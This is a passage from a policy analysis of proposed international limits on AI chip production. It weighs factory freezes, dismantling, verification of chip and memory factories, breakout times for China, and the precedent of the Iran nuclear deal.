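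Tracking new chips would work only if inspectors could watch every factory that made them. If they couldn't, the obvious fallback would be to ban production of new AI chips. A worldwide ban would stop Huawei's growth immediately and leave each country with the chips it already had. By the AI Futures Project's figures for 2026, China would then have about an eighth as much computing power as the United States.

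### Dismantling the factories

Some participants in the discussion of Plan A wanted to go further and dismantle the supply chain. One suggested destroying many of the existing AI chips, the factories, the best EUV machines and the equipment for making more of them, and dispersing the engineers. The aim was to lengthen the breakout time, the time a country would need to resume a restricted activity at scale after leaving an agreement. The participant guessed that rebuilding the industry and training leading AI systems again would take 10 to 20 years.

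One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried mainly about a secret project. A government with 100,000 hidden chips would have little advantage over the huge monitored data centres of Plan A, but it might have a decisive advantage if nobody else had many chips. The participant answered that a secret project with no new supply would shrink because AI chips mostly break after about five years, but gave no evidence for that estimate.

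Dismantling would remove the EUV machines and advanced factories on which the lead of the United States and its allies depends, while China would lose an industry that is still several years behind. If both sides later started again without EUV, China's experience of making 7 nm chips on DUV machines could be an advantage, so an agreement would have to require dismantling those machines too. Another participant proposed this and estimated that it would return chipmaking to roughly its 2005 level.

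### How long a cap would delay China

Growth in Chinese HBM gives a rough measure of how much time different terms would gain or lose. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China's capacity for making HBM, counted in wafers, grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. This is equivalent to growth of about 2.06 times a year, since 2.06⁴ is about 18. If capacity instead grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the time it takes to reach the same level is

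years = ln 18 / ln *g*.

At 1.7 times a year, this gives 5.4 years instead of four. The cases in the table are illustrations, and none of the proposals specifies these numbers. A freeze means capacity stays constant from the end of 2028 to the end of 2031.

| Case | 18-fold level reached | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement, 2.06 times a year | End of 2030 | – |
| Imported machines raise growth to 2.5 times a year | Early 2030 | 10 months earlier |
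| A cap allows one doubling a year | Early 2031 | 2 months later |
| Weaker investment slows growth to 1.7 times a year | Mid-2032 | 1.4 years later |
| Three-year freeze, then 2.06 times a year | End of 2033 | 3 years later |
| Three-year freeze, then 3 times a year | Spring 2033 | 2.3 years later |
| Growth of 2.5 times a year before the freeze, then 2.06 | Mid-2033 | 2.5 years later |

Weaker investment has a large effect here only because it starts at the end of 2026 and continues for more than five years. A deal in 2029 that reduced growth by the same amount would delay the 18-fold level by only a few months, because most of the factories would already be built or under construction.

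The freeze has a more predictable effect, but China could recover some of the lost time. Growth might reach a factor of 3 a year afterwards if toolmakers and engineers had spent the three years preparing. China could also build faster before the freeze. In the last case in the table, factories hurry to expand in 2027 and 2028, which shortens the delay by about half a year and gives China almost 50 percent more capacity during the freeze than it would otherwise have had. Negotiators could avoid this by basing the limit on capacity at an earlier date.

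A limit on wafers would still let chipmakers increase output by improving their yields. If CXMT raised its HBM yield during the freeze from 25 percent to 70 percent, about SK Hynix's level, it would get 2.8 times as much usable memory from the same number of wafers. A limit on finished stacks, or on the total computing power of new chips, would close this loophole.

All of these delays are measured against an optimistic forecast. Epoch AI's more ordinary forecast for CXMT is roughly tenfold growth by 2030. At that rate, even without an agreement, China would reach the 18-fold level around the end of 2031, a year later than in the optimistic case. This uncertainty about China's normal growth is nearly as large as the effect of weaker investment. It would therefore be hard to tell how much a modest agreement had slowed China down, but much easier to see the effect of a three-year freeze.

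A freeze on chip numbers could also bring Chinese chips closer to Nvidia's in quality. If the agreement stopped Nvidia from introducing faster chips for three years but let Huawei improve its own to the same level, Huawei could close part of the gap. Without EUV, though, it would struggle to match the density of TSMC's dies. One participant in the Plan A discussion argued for banning research into more efficient chips as well as reducing factory capacity, so that neither side could resume the race with much better hardware. Without such a ban, China could come out of the freeze with a more competitive chip, even if it had fewer factories than it had planned.

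## Whether China would accept limits, and how they could be checked

A three-year freeze would set Chinese chipmaking back by two or three years, but only if Beijing agreed to it and complied. Beijing's decision would depend largely on how well it expected to do without a deal. To check compliance, other governments would need a way to track wafers, memory and machines through Chinese factories.

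### Who needs a deal more

Astral Codex Ten argues that China would join Plan A because it shares some American worries about the speed of AI and is also losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie. This argument depends on China staying behind. Suppose China cares only about its share of the world's computing power in 2035, and negotiators offer it 16 percent. It should sign if it expects 10 percent without a deal. But if it thinks 10 and 40 percent are equally likely, its expected share is 25 percent, and it should refuse unless it puts a high value on certainty or on making AI safer.

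Washington faces the same choice as Beijing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith said that computing power would probably decide the competition and that America had a substantial advantage in it. A government that agrees with them has little reason to accept parity with China.

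| | Washington expects to stay ahead | Washington expects China to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing expects to stay behind** | Beijing wants a deal, Washington sees little need | Both want a deal |
| **Beijing expects to catch up** | Neither sees much need | Washington wants a deal, Beijing prefers to wait |

Both governments could easily believe that time favors them. Chinese officials can point to forecasts that domestic suppliers will have nearly 90 percent of the high-end market in 2026, and American officials can point to estimates that Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

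Even if Beijing expected to stay behind in chipmaking, it might not trust an American promise to supply chips after Washington cut off sales of Nvidia's H20 and then allowed them again within a few months in 2025. If China closed its chip factories in return for imports, it would have no replacement when the next dispute stopped those imports. Beijing would therefore probably accept limits on how it uses chips more readily than limits on its ability to make them.

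Under the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members could sell chipmaking machines to each other only if a council led by the United States and China agreed, so the United States could keep blocking EUV sales even after China joined. The draft would also restrict research into better chip manufacturing, including China's own EUV project, and let the council cap each year's output of AI chips. These terms would preserve China's disadvantage in chipmaking. China might still accept them to stop American AI from advancing, but not if it expected its own chipmakers to catch up.

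### "Is it actually a deal?"

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A on the forum LessWrong, doubts that China would see any need for the plan. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. It is unclear whether the American lead will grow, whether eight months would be enough for dominance, and, if so, whether Beijing would recognise the danger. The critic finds it hard to believe that a confident, rising power would decide within a few years that it needed one of the most invasive agreements in history.

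One of Plan A's authors at the AI Futures Project conceded that if China caught up, the argument that it would want a deal would be much weaker. But Washington would then be more likely to want one, because the side falling behind generally has more reason to make a deal. The critic accepted this. A deal therefore remains possible if China catches up, but the terms would have to change. Plan A leaves the United States a small advantage in computing power, which Beijing would have little reason to grant to a rival it was overtaking.

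The critic's other main objection is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't. The US president phones Xi Jinping, and they threaten each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The critic argues that agreements exist to replace this kind of confrontation with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. Under Plan A, if a call like this failed, the next step could be for each country to destroy the other's computing power.

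Either government might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing could gain from destroying both sides' chips. Beijing might also worry about what an unstable American president would do with the same power. The critic adds that experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can show whether a country has launched nuclear missiles.

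The author replied that the team would welcome a better procedure, and that openness combined with mutual deterrence would still be better than an uncontrolled race. The 2025 draft does include a procedure, under which larger training runs may use only techniques on an approved list and either government can veto additions. The Chinese company's technique would therefore stay off the list until the US government accepted it. This avoids a crisis over each new technique, but either side can block changes indefinitely, which favours whichever government is happier with things as they are.

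### Checking known factories

Inspecting chip factories is fairly ordinary regulation. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's rules for them to American controls on factories that make addictive medicines, which must register and admit inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests cameras, employee interviews, inventory audits and checks that a factory has the capacity it claims. Scher and colleagues would monitor memory, logic dies, packaging and testing, and halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors couldn't track.

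Inspectors could compare the wafers that enter a factory with the chips that leave it. If SMIC declared 5,000 wafers a month for Huawei's Ascend 950, the factory would make about 1.04 million chips a year at Morgan Stanley's assumed yield of 30 percent. By reporting a yield of 25 percent instead, SMIC could hide 174,000 of those chips a year, equivalent to 87,000 H100s.

Memory accounts would probably expose that fraud. At 144 gigabytes each, the hidden chips would need 25 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), more than Epoch AI expected Chinese factories to supply to Huawei in all of 2026. But Huawei's 950PR apparently uses a type of memory common in phones, which would be much harder to track, so inspectors would also have to count the rejected dies and watch workers destroy them. Under a similar rule in the 2025 draft, a broken finished chip counts as working until inspectors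 certify its destruction.

Chips can also be diverted after they leave the factory, as when TSMC's wafers reached Huawei through Sophgo. To catch this, inspectors would have to match each chip's serial number to a declared data centre. Scher and colleagues propose requiring governments to update their registers of large chip clusters every 90 days and to give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

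Another check is to count how many lithography exposures a factory makes per wafer. A 7 nm wafer needs many more exposures than a 28 nm wafer, so a high count would be hard to explain at a factory that claimed to make only older chips. For factories that are supposed to be closed, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests satellite images and electricity monitoring. Electricity use shows whether a factory is running, but not whether it is making phone processors or AI chips.

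Ansari argues that inspectors need to be able to tell when someone has tampered with monitoring equipment, but the equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this standard at nuclear sites. The standard works only if governments respond when inspectors find signs of tampering, such as a broken seal.

Secrecy may be the greater obstacle. American inspectors at SMIC would learn which foreign machines and spare parts keep it running, and Washington could then cut off the supply. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommends neutral inspectors and ways to share data that protect confidential information. The paper is about checking that nobody has tampered with a chip during production, but neutral inspectors could help here too.

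### Signs of a hidden factory

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that a secret factory for advanced AI chips is not practical today because it would have to be too large and complex. They expect this to change as building dangerous AI takes less computing power, since a smaller and simpler factory would then be enough. Even then, they think the factory would be easier to find than the data centres its chips could fill.

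A hidden factory would need a large clean building, constant electricity, very pure water, special gases and imported photoresist. Hundreds of experienced engineers would have to leave their known jobs to work there. These signs could help reveal it, but a legal factory for 28 nm chips shows the same ones, so the best place to hide AI chip production might be inside a legal factory. Inspectors would need access to those factories too.

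Even one missing lithography machine could allow significant secret production. If an immersion machine could process 2,900 wafers a month at 7 nm, as in the earlier illustration, they would yield about 300,000 H100-equivalents a year, a third of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. A hidden factory would also need all the other chipmaking machines and enough memory.

For now, foreign suppliers can help inspectors find China's advanced lithography machines. ASML knows how many it has sold to China, and requests for parts and repairs show which are still in use. Once Chinese toolmakers such as Aishengna can build and repair machines good enough for 7 nm chips, ASML's records will cover a shrinking share of China's machines. Inspectors would then have to count machines at Aishengna's factory and track each one to its buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten also recommend tracking chipmaking equipment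 as hidden factories become more feasible.

China kept one important chipmaking project, the EUV prototype in Shenzhen, secret for some time. This shows that inspectors could miss the development of new machines, although a laboratory with one prototype is much easier to hide than a working factory.

An agreement would also have to cover chips that already exist. Plan A estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but located the data centres for only 15 percent of the total. Governments should do much better, because they could demand sales records, while Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may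 miss smaller ones.

Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's calculation that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A hidden factory could shorten that time by adding chips every year.

### How quickly China could restart

If Chinese factories stood idle but kept their staff and machines, China's breakout time could be short. If engineers needed three months to restart the machines, the first new chips would appear after about eight months, because Epoch AI allows five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished chip. At 10,000 wafers a month, SMIC could then make about 87,000 H100-equivalents a month, if it had enough memory. China would have a million H100-equivalents about 20 months after leaving the deal.

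China could build data centres for the chips in the meantime. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that countries give four months' notice before withdrawing, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about that long. A country could also use those months to prepare its chip factories, unless the limits stayed in force until the notice period ended.

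In the first months after a breakout, existing chips would matter more than new ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development, which gives the leader time to discover this and respond. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. As this time shrinks, deterring cheating requires more monitoring. After 18.9 months in Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, far short of Plan A's five-year pause. These numbers depend on assumptions that Gan describes as illustrative.

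Judging by the model, an agreement would be harder to maintain if Chinese chipmakers did well. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is also a reason to limit chip production, which Plan A mostly allows to grow. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If a production cap slowed this to once a year, the warning time would shrink about half as fast.

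How fast China could expand after restarting depends on whether the agreement also stopped the development of better chipmaking machines.

| What the agreement stops | Time to first new chips | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production only | About eight months | Fast, with machines developed during the freeze |
| Production and development of new machines | About eight months, or longer if old machines lack parts | Slower, with the same machines as before |
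| Everything, with factories dismantled and teams dispersed | Probably several years | Slow, because China has to rebuild the industry |

If engineers kept improving their machines during the freeze, Chinese output might triple each year after the restart, growing 27-fold in three years. At the 2.06-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's optimistic case for memory, it would grow about ninefold in three years. Both rates are illustrative, but the difference would widen if a long freeze gave China time to develop a working EUV machine. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for advanced AI if governments dismantled the whole supply chain and the existing chips.

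Limits on machine development would therefore greatly slow China after a breakout, but they are among the hardest to check. Small teams can do much of the work in ordinary laboratories, and better machines for 28 nm chips have many legitimate uses.

### The Iranian precedent

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, known as the JCPOA, used breakout time in much the same way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) lists it among nonproliferation agreements that were not formal treaties. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and its stockpile of enriched uranium. These limits were meant to ensure that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors also monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, much as inspectors of a chip agreement would have to monitor Aishengna.

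The deal let Iran continue limited research on better centrifuges. The United States withdrew in May 2018, a little over two years after the limits took effect. Iran later installed more advanced centrifuges, and by 2023 American officials put its breakout time at about two weeks. Iran's progress supports including machine development in a chip agreement. The American withdrawal also gives Beijing a reason to doubt that Washington would keep such an agreement.

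Uranium is easier to monitor than chips in some important ways. Enrichment leaves tiny radioactive particles that inspectors can collect from surfaces, while an AI chip leaves no comparable trace. Physicists also know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, and that amount stays about the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a hidden stock of chips 27 times too small would be large enough three years later, even if nobody added to it.
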